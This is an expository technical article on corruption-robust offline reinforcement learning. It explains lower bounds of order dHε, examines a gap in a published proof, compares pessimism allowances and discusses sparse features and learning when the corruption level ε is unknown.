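An offline learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data to check a suspicious record. Zhang and colleagues prove in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the floor for offline learning is of order dHε, where ε is the fraction of tuples that are corrupted, H is the horizon, and d is the number of features in a linear MDP. A tabular MDP with S states and A actions is the special case d = SA, with one feature for each state-action pair.

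The clean dataset consists of N tuples whose state-action pairs are drawn independently from a distribution ν. The theorem holds even if the learner chooses ν, as long as it does so before knowing anything about the rewards. It also holds if the adversary changes only the rewards. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites this work as showing that a loss roughly linear in ε is the best possible for a single agent.

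### A tree with self-loops

The proof uses tree-shaped tables. Every episode begins in the state at the top. In a state with children, half of the actions lead down to a child and the other half are *self-loops*, which leave the agent where it is. States without children have only self-loops.

Take a tabular problem with S = 5 states and A = 4 actions, so d = 20, and let H = 100 and ε = 0.01. The states form a tree in which the top state has two children, and one of these has two children of its own. Of the 20 state-action pairs, four lead down the tree and 16 are self-loops.

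In such a tree, the agent can reach any state quickly and then repeat one action for the rest of the episode. With four actions, each full level has twice as many states as the one above, so 20 levels hold about a million states. Zhang and colleagues require S to be at most (A/2)^(H/2), which leaves roughly half the episode or more for self-loops. In the five-state tree, the agent reaches the bottom in two steps and has 98 steps left.

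### Hiding a reward on the rarest pair

The frequencies of the d pairs under ν add up to 1, so at least one pair has a frequency of 1/d or less. In the example, the rarest pair holds at most 5% of the data. No choice of ν can raise this limit, because sampling all pairs equally gives each exactly 5%, and any other choice makes some pair rarer.

The proof compares two environments, M and M′, with the same tree but different rewards. In M, only one state-action pair ever gives a reward. This visible pair is a self-loop at the bottom of the tree, and its reward is 1 with probability dε/2 and 0 otherwise. In M′, the visible pair has the same reward distribution, but the rarest pair, called the hidden pair, also gives a reward of 1 with probability dε. In the example, dε/2 is 0.1 and dε is 0.2.

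Suppose for now that the hidden pair is also a self-loop at the bottom. The best policy in M repeats the visible pair 98 times and earns 9.8 on average. The best policy in M′ repeats the hidden pair and earns 19.6.

The adversary leaves data from M unchanged. In data from M′, it changes every reward of 1 on the hidden pair to 0, so the result looks like data from M. If the dataset has 100,000 tuples, about 5,000 belong to the hidden pair and about 1,000 of those have a reward of 1, which is as many as the adversary may change. Filtering out extreme values does not remove the false records, because 80% of the hidden pair's records have a reward of 0 even in clean data from M′.

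A learner that always repeats the visible pair loses 9.8 in M′, and one that always repeats the hidden pair loses 9.8 in M. Dividing the time equally between them loses 4.9 in both, and no policy does better in the worse of the two environments. In general, the loss is at least (H−D)·dε/4, where D is the number of levels in the tree. (This formula counts one step fewer than the agent really has, so it gives 4.85 here.)

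The adversary does not corrupt any transitions here, unlike in the online three-state problem. The loss grows with the horizon because the agent acts on the same false estimate at every step.

### How likely the learner is to fail

The adversary runs out of budget if the hidden pair has more than εN rewarded records. Zhang and colleagues show that the hidden pair appears no more often than expected with probability at least 1/2. When that happens, the number of rewarded records is also no higher than expected with probability at least 1/2. The erasure therefore fits the budget with probability at least 1/4.

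Whenever the erasure fits, the learner must do badly in M or M′, but which one can vary. So if the erasure fits with probability 1/4, the learner is only guaranteed to fail with probability at least 1/8 in one of the two.

We can restore the figure of 1/4 by directly counting the rewarded records. A tuple is a rewarded record of the hidden pair with probability at most (1/d)·dε = ε, so the number of such records is binomial with mean at most εN. When εN is a whole number, the count is at most εN with probability at least 1/2, as in the online proof. The learner then fails with probability at least 1/4 in one of the two environments.

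An adversary that acts in both environments can raise this to 1/2. Huber's adversary, which sees no data and has no budget that can run out, can insert false records of the hidden pair, with a reward in M and without one in M′. In the example, inserting 0.99% of the records this way gives the two datasets the same distribution, with 4.95% of all records showing the hidden pair without a reward and 0.99% showing it with one.

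The theorem is worded more strongly than its proof supports. According to the theorem, no algorithm has a probability above 1/4 of beating order dHε on every problem. Two environments are not enough to prove this, because a learner that picks one of the two policies by coin toss returns the best one with probability 1/2 in each environment. A proof of the stronger claim needs more candidate environments. In a later lower bound for offline learning, Ye and colleagues (2024) hide the best action at random among d−1 actions, so a guess is right with probability 1/(d−1).

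### A gap in the proof and a repair

The loss calculated above depends on the agent repeating the hidden pair, but the published proof does not guarantee that it can. Zhang and colleagues choose the rarest of all d pairs as the hidden pair, and its action may lead down the tree. The agent can take such an action only once per episode.

Suppose the learner collects 4% of its data on each of the four downward actions and 5.25% on each of the 16 self-loops. The rarest pair is then a downward action. With a reward probability of 0.2, it adds at most 0.2 to an episode in M′, while the visible pair still earns 9.8, so the best policy in M′ is to go to the visible pair, as in M. A learner that trusts the corrupted data therefore loses nothing in either environment, and the argument gives no floor.

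The theorem still holds, because its bound depends on the size of the table only through d. A single state with d actions is a table of dimension d, and every action in it is a self-loop, so the construction works as intended and gives a floor of dHε/4. The gap concerns tables with many states and few actions.

For these tables, it is enough to choose the hidden pair from the self-loops only, a restriction that Zhang and colleagues do not make. No state has more than A/2 downward actions, so at least half of all pairs are self-loops, and the rarest self-loop has frequency at most 2/d. The adversary can therefore hide a reward probability of dε/2 on it. If the visible pair, which must be a different self-loop, gives a reward with probability dε/4, the rest of the proof still holds. The floor becomes (H−D)·dε/8, half of the original.

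The repair usually lowers the floor by less than this. A tree with S states has S − 1 links, so if each downward action leads to a different child, the other SA − S + 1 state-action pairs are all self-loops. With four actions per state, self-loops make up more than three quarters of the pairs, and the floor shrinks by less than a quarter. In the five-state tree, the rarest of the 16 self-loops accounts for at most 6.25% of the data, so the adversary can hide a reward probability of 0.16 instead of 0.2.

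*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the same construction but takes the hidden pair from the last level of the tree, where every action is a self-loop. This avoids the problem, although the paper does not present the change as a correction. The proof assumes that the data came from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, so it does not cover a learner that picks ν for itself.

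Ye and colleagues give a floor of dζ/n, where ζ is the total corruption over n episodes and each episode's rewards sum to at most 1. The n episodes contain nH rewards. If the adversary changes a fraction ε of them by at most 1/H each, then ζ is at most εn and the floor is of order dε. Rescaling to rewards of up to 1 per step multiplies the floor by H, which gives dHε again.

### Comparison with the online floor

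Zhang and colleagues proved in their earlier paper an online floor of ε/(2(1−γ)) for a learner that commits to one action, and half that for one that randomises. The table compares the online floor with the offline floor at ε = 0.01 and a horizon of 100, where the largest possible return is 100.

| Problem | Loss if the learner commits | Loss if it divides its choices equally |
|---|---|---|
| Online, three states | 0.5 | 0.25 |
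| Offline, five-state tree, hidden pair among the 16 self-loops | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Offline, five-state tree, using only that half of the pairs are self-loops | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Offline, one state with 20 actions | 10 | 5 |

With one state and 20 actions, the offline floor is exactly d = 20 times the online floor. In the five-state tree, the factor is about 16, which is the number of self-loops.

However, ε is a fraction of episodes in the online floor and a fraction of tuples in the offline floor. If each 100-step episode has one decisive transition, an online adversary allowed to corrupt 1% of all tuples could falsify that transition in every episode.

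The three-state problem is also very small. In larger online problems, the floor also rises with dimension if the adversary sees each action. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* credits the lower bound of order d·C for linear bandits to 2021 work by Bogunovic and colleagues.

The offline and online settings still differ in what the adversary needs to know. Offline, it needs only ν. Zhang and colleagues note that their construction works even if the adversary has never looked at the dataset, as with the insertion of false records described above. The learner has already fixed how often each pair appears, so the adversary knows in advance which pair it can falsify by corrupting the least data. Online, a learner that acts at random can keep an adversary that must commit first from knowing this.

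### Many estimation tasks with one corruption budget

Zhang and colleagues attribute the factor d to what they call a multi-task learning effect. In a tabular problem, the learner must estimate d separate mean rewards to choose well, and each tuple carries information about only one of them. These d tasks share one dataset and therefore one corruption budget, all of which the adversary can use on a single task. In the example, one pair holds 5% of the dataset, so corrupting 1% of the whole dataset can corrupt 20% of that pair's records, which is a contamination level of dε instead of ε.

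The attack is so damaging because it concentrates the corruption on one pair. Random faults in 1% of the tuples would affect about 1% of each pair's records and move each average reward by at most about 0.01, whereas the attack moves one average by 0.2.

Estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian also requires estimating d numbers, but its unavoidable error does not grow with d because every data point has an entry for each coordinate. If the adversary corrupts 1% of the points, it can corrupt only 1% of the entries for any coordinate. It cannot raise that share to 20% for one coordinate by leaving the others alone.

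The rewards in a table can also be written as a vector mean, which shows why the error depends on d. Each tuple becomes a vector of length d, with the reward in the position of its state-action pair and zeros elsewhere. Changing a fraction ε of the rewards moves the average of these vectors by at most ε, whatever d is. But each entry of the average is a pair's mean reward multiplied by its frequency, so the learner has to divide by the frequency to recover the mean reward. If the frequency is 1/d, an error of ε in the entry becomes an error of dε in the mean reward. With 20 pairs and ε = 0.01, that error is 0.2.

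Supervised learning avoids the factor d for a related reason. Its guarantees usually bound the average error over the distribution that produced the data. If the estimate for one pair is wrong by 0.2 and that pair makes up 5% of the data, it adds only 0.01 to the average error, which is again ε. But a policy can spend almost the whole episode on a pair that is rare in the data, and the error is then 0.2 at each of those steps.

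In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the dimension factor is avoidable in easier tasks, such as estimating the value of a given policy. Their construction gives part of the answer. In the example with a single state and 20 actions, the policy that always chooses the hidden action is worth 0 in M and 20 in M′. The data look the same in both, so every estimate is wrong by at least 10 in one of them. If the data come instead from the policy being evaluated, corrupting 1% of the rewards moves the average reward per step by at most 0.01, and the estimated value of a 100-step episode by at most 1. The dimension factor therefore also appears in policy evaluation when the policy depends on a state-action pair that is rare in the data, but disappears when the data come from that policy.

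The floor describes the hardest environments, and many others are easier. With 20 equally sampled actions in one state and plenty of data, an adversary that changes 1% of the rewards can alter the observed difference between two actions by at most 0.2. If the best action leads the rest by more than 0.2, it still has the highest observed average. If its lead is smaller, a learner that picks the highest observed average loses at most 0.2 per step, which is twice the unavoidable loss for a learner that commits to one action.

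### Why the floor stops growing when d reaches 1/ε

The hidden pair gives a reward of 1 with probability dε, which cannot exceed 1, so the construction works only up to d = 1/ε. At that point the rarest pair makes up at most a fraction ε of the data, and the adversary can rewrite every record of it. Increasing d further does not raise the floor, because the adversary already has complete control of that pair and no policy can lose more than the largest possible return. For a single state with d actions, the floor is H/4 times the smaller of dε and 1.

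At ε = 0.01, the limit is reached at d = 100. The learner then loses at least 25 out of a possible 100 in M or M′, or 50 if it commits to one action. Hiding the good action among many makes the loss even larger. Suppose one of 100 equally sampled actions, chosen at random, always gives a reward of 1 and the other 99 give 0. Erasing every reward means changing about 1% of the tuples, which the adversary can do at least half the time. When this happens, the learner sees no rewards and guesses the wrong action 99 times out of 100.

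Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d is of order 1/ε or more. A tabular MDP with 2,500 states and four actions has d = 10,000, so about one false tuple in 10,000 is enough to reach this limit. In a linear MDP with ten features, the limit is about one in ten, regardless of the number of states.

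## Which policies the data cover: what sets the size of the offline floor

The loss depends on how often the data include the state-action pairs that a good policy uses. The floor of order dHε arises when the best policy depends on the rarest of the d pairs in the data. Many datasets come from people or programs that already act fairly well, so the pairs that matter are common and an adversary can do less harm.

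### A bandit with a known level of corruption

A one-step problem shows this most simply. The derivation below does not come from a published source. Suppose the learner knows ε and has plenty of data on several actions, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Action a makes up a fraction ν(a) of the records. An adversary that changes the rewards in a fraction ε of all records can move the average reward of action a by at most ε/ν(a), even if every record it changes is for that action.

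A pessimistic learner subtracts this amount from each observed average and picks the action with the highest result. Let m(a) be the true mean reward of action a, and L(a) its observed average minus the allowance ε/ν(a). The observed average is within ε/ν(a) of the truth, so L(a) lies between m(a) − 2ε/ν(a) and m(a). If a* is the best action and â is the one the learner picks, then

m(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ m(a*) − 2ε/ν(a*).

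The loss is therefore at most 2ε/ν(a*). Neither the number of other actions nor their frequencies appear in this bound.

Suppose ε = 1% and the best action has an average reward of 0.8 and makes up half of the data. Another action makes up 1% of the data and its true reward is always 0, but the adversary changes every recorded reward for it to 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average in the data chooses the rare action and loses 0.8. The pessimistic learner subtracts 0.02 from the best action's average and 1 from the rare one's, which leaves 0.78 and 0, so it picks the best action. Its loss here can never exceed 0.04, however many actions there are.

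If the data instead contain d actions in equal shares, the bound becomes 2dε. The learner loses at most dε in this case, as shown earlier for equally sampled actions, since all the allowances are equal and it picks the action with the highest average. The factor of 2 matters when a competing action is much better covered than the best one, because the adversary can lower the best action's average by ε/ν(a*) and the learner then subtracts the same amount again.

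No learner can do much better than the pessimistic learner's bound. Suppose two actions each make up a fraction p of the data, and all other actions give zero reward. One of the two has a mean reward of 0.5, and the other has a mean reward of either 0.5 − ε/(2p) or 0.5 + ε/(2p). By changing a fraction ε of the records, the adversary can make both cases look the same, so a learner that commits to one action falls short of the best action by ε/(2p) in one of them. With p = 5% and ε = 1%, this floor is 0.1, while the pessimistic learner's bound is 0.4.

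The argument also works if the adversary can falsify the recorded actions. The learner then uses the action frequencies in the corrupted data, which understate the frequency of the best action by at most ε.

### Robust value iteration

In a longer problem, the value of an action also depends on what follows it. Zhang and colleagues handle this in linear MDPs with *robust least-squares value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the episode:

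1. Split the tuples at random into H equal groups, one for each step of the episode.
2. Begin with the last step, after which there is nothing left to earn.
3. Label each tuple in that step's group with its reward plus the estimated value of its next state.
4. Fit a linear function of the features to these labels, using a regression method that tolerates false data.
5. Subtract an allowance for error, if the version in use has one, and clip the result to the range of possible values. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest result, which becomes the estimated value of the state.
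6. Go back one step and repeat from point 3.

The split keeps the value estimates independent of the tuples they help label, which simplifies the proof but leaves each regression with only N/H tuples. The adversary has to corrupt the data before the random split, so in a large dataset each group receives about the same share of corrupted tuples.

Zhang and colleagues assume two properties of the regression method, both common in robust statistics. Suppose the labels have noise level γ and the dataset is large enough for sampling error to vanish. First, if the data have uniform coverage ξ, the fitted weights differ from the true ones by at most order γε/ξ. Second, for any coverage, the squared prediction error, averaged over the clean data distribution, is at most order γ²ε.

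Uniform coverage ξ is the average squared component of the feature vectors along the direction where that average is smallest. In the tabular case, it is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so their average squared components along d perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, and the smallest of these is at most 1/d. Therefore ξ cannot exceed 1/d.

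With uniform coverage, the algorithm needs no allowance. Error in the value estimates lowers the policy's return by at most 2H times the largest error, and the noise level of the labels is at most σ + H, where σ is the noise in the rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss remaining with unlimited data is at most of order (σ+H)H²ε/ξ. For constant σ this is H³ε/ξ, or dH³ε with the best possible coverage. The floor of dHε has the same dependence on d and ε but is smaller by a factor of H².

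One factor of H in the theorem appears unnecessary. Multiplying 2H by the regression error (σ+H)ε/ξ gives order H²ε/ξ. The random split prevents all the false tuples from landing in one group and raising its contamination to Hε, which would require another factor of H. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for partial coverage does treat each group as having contamination ε.

This factor affects how much corruption the guarantee can tolerate. Suppose there are 20 equally common pairs and the horizon is 100. Ignoring constants, H³ε/ξ is below the largest possible loss only if fewer than five tuples in a million are false. The limit for H²ε/ξ is five in ten thousand.

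Uniform coverage is a stricter requirement than necessary. If a single state-action pair makes up less than a fraction ε of the data, the adversary can rewrite every record of that pair, and the guarantee becomes vacuous even if no good policy ever uses it.

### When the data cover only some policies

The relative condition number κ measures how well the data cover one chosen comparison policy. Along each direction in feature space, the features have one mean square under the comparison policy and another in the data, and κ is the largest ratio of the first to the second. In a bandit, a policy that always picks action a has κ = 1/ν(a), so the bound derived above is 2κε.

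If the mean squared prediction error is γ²ε on the data, it is at most κγ²ε on the pairs that the comparison policy visits, so the root-mean-square error there is at most γ√(κε). But the learner's own policy may favor exactly those pairs whose values the regression overestimates, and these may be rare in the data. The algorithm therefore now needs an allowance for this error.

Zhang and colleagues call the allowance a pessimism bonus, although the algorithm subtracts it. If it is at least as large as the estimation error at every pair, the loss relative to the comparison policy is at most twice the sum of the allowances along that policy's path. This is the bandit argument applied at every step. Their theorem bounds the loss that remains with unlimited data by order

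((σ+H)H + H²√d)·√(dκε).

For constant σ, this is dH²√(κε). People often shorten the result to √(κε), which omits the large factor dH². One √d arises because the allowance has to cover the error at each pair, but the regression bounds only the average error. The other arises because the adversary can falsify features as well as rewards and so make a rare direction look common. Guarding against this adds an error proportional to the length of the weight vector, which can be H√d.

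In a bandit with 20 actions where the best action makes up half of the data, κ is 2. At 1% corruption, the theorem's formula gives a loss of 2.8, more than the largest possible reward, although the simple pessimistic learner loses at most 0.04.

The comparison policy can be any policy, not only the best one. If the delivery robot's log contains no recharging, every policy that recharges has an infinite κ, and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to it. The guarantee still holds relative to every policy that the log covers. The algorithm requires ε, or a close upper bound on it, to set the allowance.

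Coverage of one good policy also matters when the data are clean. In the tabular setting, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of samples in terms of the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*, the tabular counterpart of κ. Pessimistic value iteration matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. On clean data, poor coverage increases the number of samples needed, whereas under contamination it also raises the loss that remains however many samples are collected.

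### Two ways to set the allowance

Suppose the adversary leaves the features alone and changes at most a fraction ε of the labels, each by at most 2H. Ordinary least squares then shifts the estimate at a feature vector φ by

φᵀΛ⁻¹b, with b = (1/N)·Σφᵢyᵢ,

where Λ is the covariance of the features in the data, with a small constant added to its diagonal, and yᵢ is the change to label i. There are two natural ways to bound this shift.

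The vector b has length at most 2Hε, because only a fraction ε of its terms are nonzero. This gives an allowance of order Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), which Lykouris and colleagues used in their online algorithm. Zhang and colleagues introduced an alternative that applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with distances weighted by Λ. The average of yᵢ² is at most 4H²ε, and its square root gives an allowance of order H√ε·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

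In the tabular setting, the allowance of Lykouris and colleagues becomes Hε/ν(s,a), as in the bandit, and that of Zhang and colleagues becomes H√(ε/ν(s,a)). At 1% corruption, these are 0.04H and 0.2H for a state-action pair with 25% of the data, and 0.2H and 0.45H for a pair with 5%. For a pair with 1% of the data, both reach H, the largest possible error. The allowance of Lykouris and colleagues is thus never worse in this setting.

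With general features, the comparison can reverse. In a direction where the squared component of the feature vectors averages λ, a typical component is about √λ. The allowance of Lykouris and colleagues divides this by λ and comes to about Hε/√λ, which grows without limit as coverage worsens and λ approaches zero. The other allowance divides it by √λ and stays at about H√ε, so it is the smaller of the two when λ < ε.

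Zhang and colleagues compared the two allowances in a simulation with a million records, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. The features came from a three-dimensional truncated Gaussian distribution. Two directions had a variance of 1, and the researchers gradually reduced the variance of the third towards zero. For each setting, they averaged both allowances over 1,000 test points and computed the largest shift an adversary could cause.

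With good coverage, Lykouris and colleagues' allowance was close to the largest possible shift, but it rose steeply as the third variance fell. Zhang and colleagues' allowance started higher and hardly changed. The shift stayed bounded, so neither allowance was accurate over the whole range.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the new allowance would also let the online algorithm tolerate more corruption. In linear MDPs, the tolerated fraction of corrupted episodes would rise from T^(−3/4) to T^(−1/2), where T is the number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes, that is an increase from 0.1% to 1%, ignoring constants.

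### Why a square root of ε can be unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better allowance could replace √ε with ε under partial coverage. One can in tabular problems with bounded rewards, where value iteration with the allowance Hε/ν(s,a) loses at most 2H²ε times the average of 1/ν(s,a) over the state-action pairs that the comparison policy visits. This bound follows from their result on pessimism, although they do not state it.

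For general linear features, a small example (again not from the literature) shows that no method can guarantee order ε in terms of κ alone. Consider a one-step problem with two features and ε = 1%:

- In 1% of the records, the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. The mean reward of these records is either 0 or 1, and the learner does not know which.
- In the other 99%, the first feature is 0 and the second is 1. The mean reward is 0.05.
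- The learned policy will face a situation that offers two actions. The *safe* action has the features of the 99% and pays 0.05. The *risky* action has a first feature of 0.1 and a second feature of 0, so it pays either 0 or 0.1.

With probability at least 1/2, the adversary can rewrite the whole 1% and remove all information about the risky action. Whichever action the learner then commits to, it loses √ε/2 = 0.05 in one of the two cases. Yet the data cover the risky action well as measured by κ, which equals 1 because the average square of the first feature is 0.01 in the data and 0.1² = 0.01 for a policy that takes the risky action.

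The same construction works for any small ε, with √ε in place of 0.1. The data contain a few very informative records, and the adversary can falsify all of them at once. Because κ compares only average squares, it can be the same for this dataset as for one in which many records each carry a little information. This cannot happen in the tabular case, because every feature is 0 or 1.

The dependence on κ and ε in the partial-coverage theorem is therefore the best possible for linear problems, at least when κ is close to 1. The factor dH² may still be too large.

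### General function classes and weighted records

Modern systems usually estimate values with neural networks instead of linear functions. Ye and colleagues (2023) handle general function classes, including neural networks, by combining pessimistic value iteration with the weighted regression used in the online algorithms.

The total reward in each episode is at most 1. They measure corruption by how much the adversary changes the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, and ζ is the sum of these changes over every step of all n episodes. The adversary acts while the data are being collected, so a false next state also alters the rest of the episode. The adversary of Zhang and colleagues edits a finished dataset instead.

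The error of ordinary least squares grows like √ζ, for the same reason that the loss of natural policy gradient grows like √ε. Ye and colleagues avoid the square root by dividing each record's squared error by a weight that is at least 1 and grows with the record's *uncertainty*. Uncertainty measures how far two candidate functions can differ at that record compared with how far they differ on the whole dataset.

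Let E be the root of the weighted sum of squared errors, and let α be a constant that sets how strongly uncertainty raises the weights. Corruption now contributes at most order αζE, because a record on which the error could be large also has a large weight. Apart from a term that does not depend on corruption, E² is at most of order αζE, so E is at most of order αζ, which is linear in ζ. A smaller α reduces the effect of corruption but also makes more of the honest records count for less.

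An online learner can compute each weight when the record arrives. Offline, every weight depends on all the others, so Ye and colleagues start with weights of 1 and recompute them until no weight more than doubles in a round. The weights never fall and cannot exceed a fixed limit, so the procedure must stop.

The main theorem gives a corruption term of ζ/n multiplied by a coverage coefficient for the best policy. In a bandit, this coefficient is about 1/ν(a*), and the bound matches the simple pessimistic learner's up to constants. But the coefficient depends on the weights and therefore on ζ. In the example with the risky action, it grows like 1/√ε, so the bound is of order √ε even though it looks linear in ε.

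Ye and colleagues remove the weights from the bound by assuming a *well-explored* dataset, in which any two candidate functions that differ anywhere also differ noticeably on average over the data. For linear functions, this amounts to uniform coverage. When ξ is of order 1/d, the corruption term becomes dζ/n, which matches the lower bound they adapted from the tree construction. If corruption is measured by ζ, this closes the gap in horizon dependence that Zhang and colleagues' theorem left under uniform coverage.

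Ye and colleagues also tested a neural-network version, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten networks, on three simulated robots. They corrupted either rewards or transitions, randomly or adversarially. Over ten random seeds, this version beat the same method without weights in all twelve combinations of robot and corruption type, and its average return was 104% higher. About two thirds of the gain came from the half-cheetah robot, whose returns are on a larger scale. On the other two robots, the average return was 53% higher. The experiments tuned α, although the theory derives it from a known ζ.

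### What the horizon costs

The size of ζ for a given fraction of corrupted tuples depends on how much each false tuple can add to it. A false next state can change the expected value by as much as 1, the most an episode can earn, so corrupting a fraction ε of the nH tuples gives ζ of up to εnH. Ye and colleagues use this conversion. The term dζ/n is then dHε, or dH²ε if we rescale rewards so that each step can earn 1. If the adversary can change only rewards, the rescaled term is dHε, like the lower bound.

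The lower bound of dHε needs only false rewards. False transitions increase the loss by another factor of H when ε is small, as a two-state example that does not appear in these papers shows. Each state has ten actions, so there are d = 20 state-action pairs, all equally common in the data. The agent begins in a start state that gives no reward. A goal state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent never leaves it. The horizon is 100, and the adversary controls one tuple in 10,000.

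From the start state, a *visible* action leads to the goal with probability 0.001 on each attempt. A *hidden* action leads there with probability 0 or 0.002. The other actions never leave the start state. The hidden action makes up 5% of the data. If its success probability is 0.002, its successes make up 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 of all tuples, and the adversary can erase them by changing the next state in those tuples.

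Repeating the visible action earns about 4.8 per episode. Repeating the hidden one earns either nothing or about 9.3, so a learner that commits to one of the two loses at least 4.5 in one case. Splitting its choices equally between them still loses more than 2. If the same probabilities described rewards of 1 instead of moves to the goal, committing to the wrong action would lose only 0.1. A false transition does more damage because the agent has a chance to reach the goal at every step, and once there it earns reward for the rest of the episode.

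In general, this loss is of order dH²ε as long as dHε is at most about 1. When dHε reaches about 1, the loss is already a constant fraction of the largest possible return, and it remains so for larger ε because a bigger budget cannot weaken the adversary. Both H²ε/ξ, the corrected form of the uniform-coverage bound, and the rescaled dζ/n therefore have the right dependence on the horizon when coverage is as even as possible and the adversary can falsify transitions. If it can falsify only rewards, the right order is dHε.

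A gap between the upper and lower bounds remains when corruption is measured by the relative change in transition probabilities at each step. Ye and colleagues (2024) limit this change in their work, which learns a model of the transitions. Under uniform coverage, their offline upper bound exceeds their lower bound by a factor of H. The two-state example doesn't settle this case, because reducing a probability from 0.002 to 0 is a small absolute change but the largest possible relative reduction.

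### When only a few features matter

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs in which only a few of the features, s out of d, affect rewards and transitions, and the learner does not know which ones. An adversary inspects the dataset and then corrupts a fraction ε of whole trajectories. The paper limits each feature to between −1 and 1 instead of limiting the length of the feature vector, so ξ need not shrink as d grows. For example, if each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, ξ is exactly 1.

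The following losses remain in their theorems when data are plentiful, up to logarithmic factors. The last column gives the values for H = 1, s = κ = 2, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| Coverage | Regression method | Loss due to corruption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Fast | H³s√ε/ξ | 0.2 |
| Best policy only | Slow | H³√(κsε) | 0.2 |
| Best policy only | Fast | H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4) | 0.63 |

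None of these expressions contains a power of d, but they are not always smaller than the earlier bounds. In the same scaling, Tran and colleagues put the loss of ordinary robust value iteration under uniform coverage at order √d·ε/ξ times a power of H. Ignoring H, s√ε is smaller than √d·ε only if d exceeds s²/ε. With five relevant features and 1% corruption, the new bound is smaller only when there are more than 2,500 features.

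When the data cover only the best policy, value iteration with allowances can make too large an allowance in total. The learner does not know which features matter, so at each state-action pair it must allow for the most harmful set of 2s features, since the fitted weights and the true ones may use different sets of s. This set can change from pair to pair, so the total can exceed what any single set would justify.

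In Tran and colleagues' example, the squared allowance is at most twice what the worst fixed set requires. The problem is clearer in a bandit with 10,000 actions, each with its own feature. Suppose s = 2, and both the data and the comparison policy choose actions uniformly at random, so κ = 1. Each action has a frequency of 1/10,000, so √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about 100 at every action. For a fixed set of four features, the root mean square is only 2.

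Tran and colleagues avoid this with an *actor-critic* method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The critic takes a fixed policy and, from all sparse value functions that fit the data well enough, returns the one that gives the policy the lowest value at the start of the episode. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with higher values under this function. Because the policy is fixed before the evaluation, the critic only has to be pessimistic about the policy's total value, not separately at each state-action pair.

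The critic's search over sparse functions takes a lot of computation. Tran and colleagues have no polynomial-time algorithm for this case, even with the fast regression method. Dropping the sparsity requirement from the search would bring back a factor of √d.

The floor also depends on the dimension d when the problem is sparse. In the earlier lower bound for a single state with d actions, each action has its own feature and only the visible and hidden actions have nonzero reward, so the sparsity s is at most 2. For one step with 20 equally common actions and 1% corruption, a learner that commits to one action still loses dε/2, or 0.1.

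The theorems allow for this because coverage is poor here, with κ = d and ξ = 1/d. With s = 2, the bound √(κsε) becomes √(2dε), or 0.63 in the example, and s√ε/ξ becomes 4, which is more than the largest possible reward. Sparsity helps when each record carries information about many features, as with the independent coin tosses, but not when each record concerns only one feature, because the adversary can still concentrate its budget on the rare records that matter.

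The example with the risky action has only two features, so it also limits what is possible in sparse problems. If its rewards are rescaled slightly to fit the assumptions of Tran and colleagues, it rules out any guarantee better than order √ε in terms of κ and s alone. Their slow regression method reaches this rate. It is not known whether a fast method can improve on ε^(1/4), or whether the factor of H³ is necessary.

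## Not knowing how much data is corrupted

The pessimistic learner of the last section subtracts ε/ν(a) from the observed average of each action, so it has to know ε. The owner of a real dataset rarely knows what fraction of it is corrupted. Zhang and colleagues prove in their offline paper that an algorithm that doesn't know ε can do very badly when the data cover some actions poorly. Their result applies to any offline algorithm whose loss on clean data tends to zero as the dataset grows. For every ε up to 1/2, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 on which an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of the tuples makes the algorithm lose at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/4.

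### One dataset with two explanations

The proof uses a bandit with two actions, or arms, whose rewards are always 0 or 1. The *rare* arm makes up a fraction p of the records and the *common* arm makes up the rest. The common arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. In the *clean* world, the rare arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/(2p), and the adversary changes nothing. In the *forged* world, that probability is 1/2 − ε/(2p), and the adversary changes some of the rare arm's recorded 0s to 1s until the data look like those from the clean world.

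We can count the changes by using the same random number to set the rare arm's reward in both worlds, as with the coins earlier. The two rewards then differ with probability ε/p, the gap between the two success probabilities. (The published proof gives half this figure, an error that does not affect the result.) Since the rare arm makes up a fraction p of the records, the adversary has to change a fraction p × ε/p = ε of the whole dataset on average, which equals its budget. With p = 5% and ε = 1%, the rare arm's average reward is 0.6 in the clean world and 0.4 in the forged one, and choosing the wrong arm lowers the average reward by 0.1.

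In general, the wrong choice reduces expected reward by ε/(2p), so the loss grows as the arm becomes rarer. Zhang and colleagues set p = ε, the smallest value that keeps both probabilities between 0 and 1. The rare arm's reward is then always 1 in the clean world and always 0 in the forged one.

Suppose the dataset has 100,000 records and ε = 0.01. About 1,000 records show the rare arm, all with a reward of 1. Either these rewards are all true and the rare arm is better than the common one by 0.5, or the adversary forged them all and the rare arm is worse by 0.5. A dataset ten times as large would contain about 10,000 such records, and the same two explanations would still be possible.

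An algorithm that succeeds on clean data has to choose the rare arm here, because in the clean world choosing the common arm would lose 0.5 no matter how much data it had. In the forged world it receives the same data, so it makes the same choice and loses 0.5.

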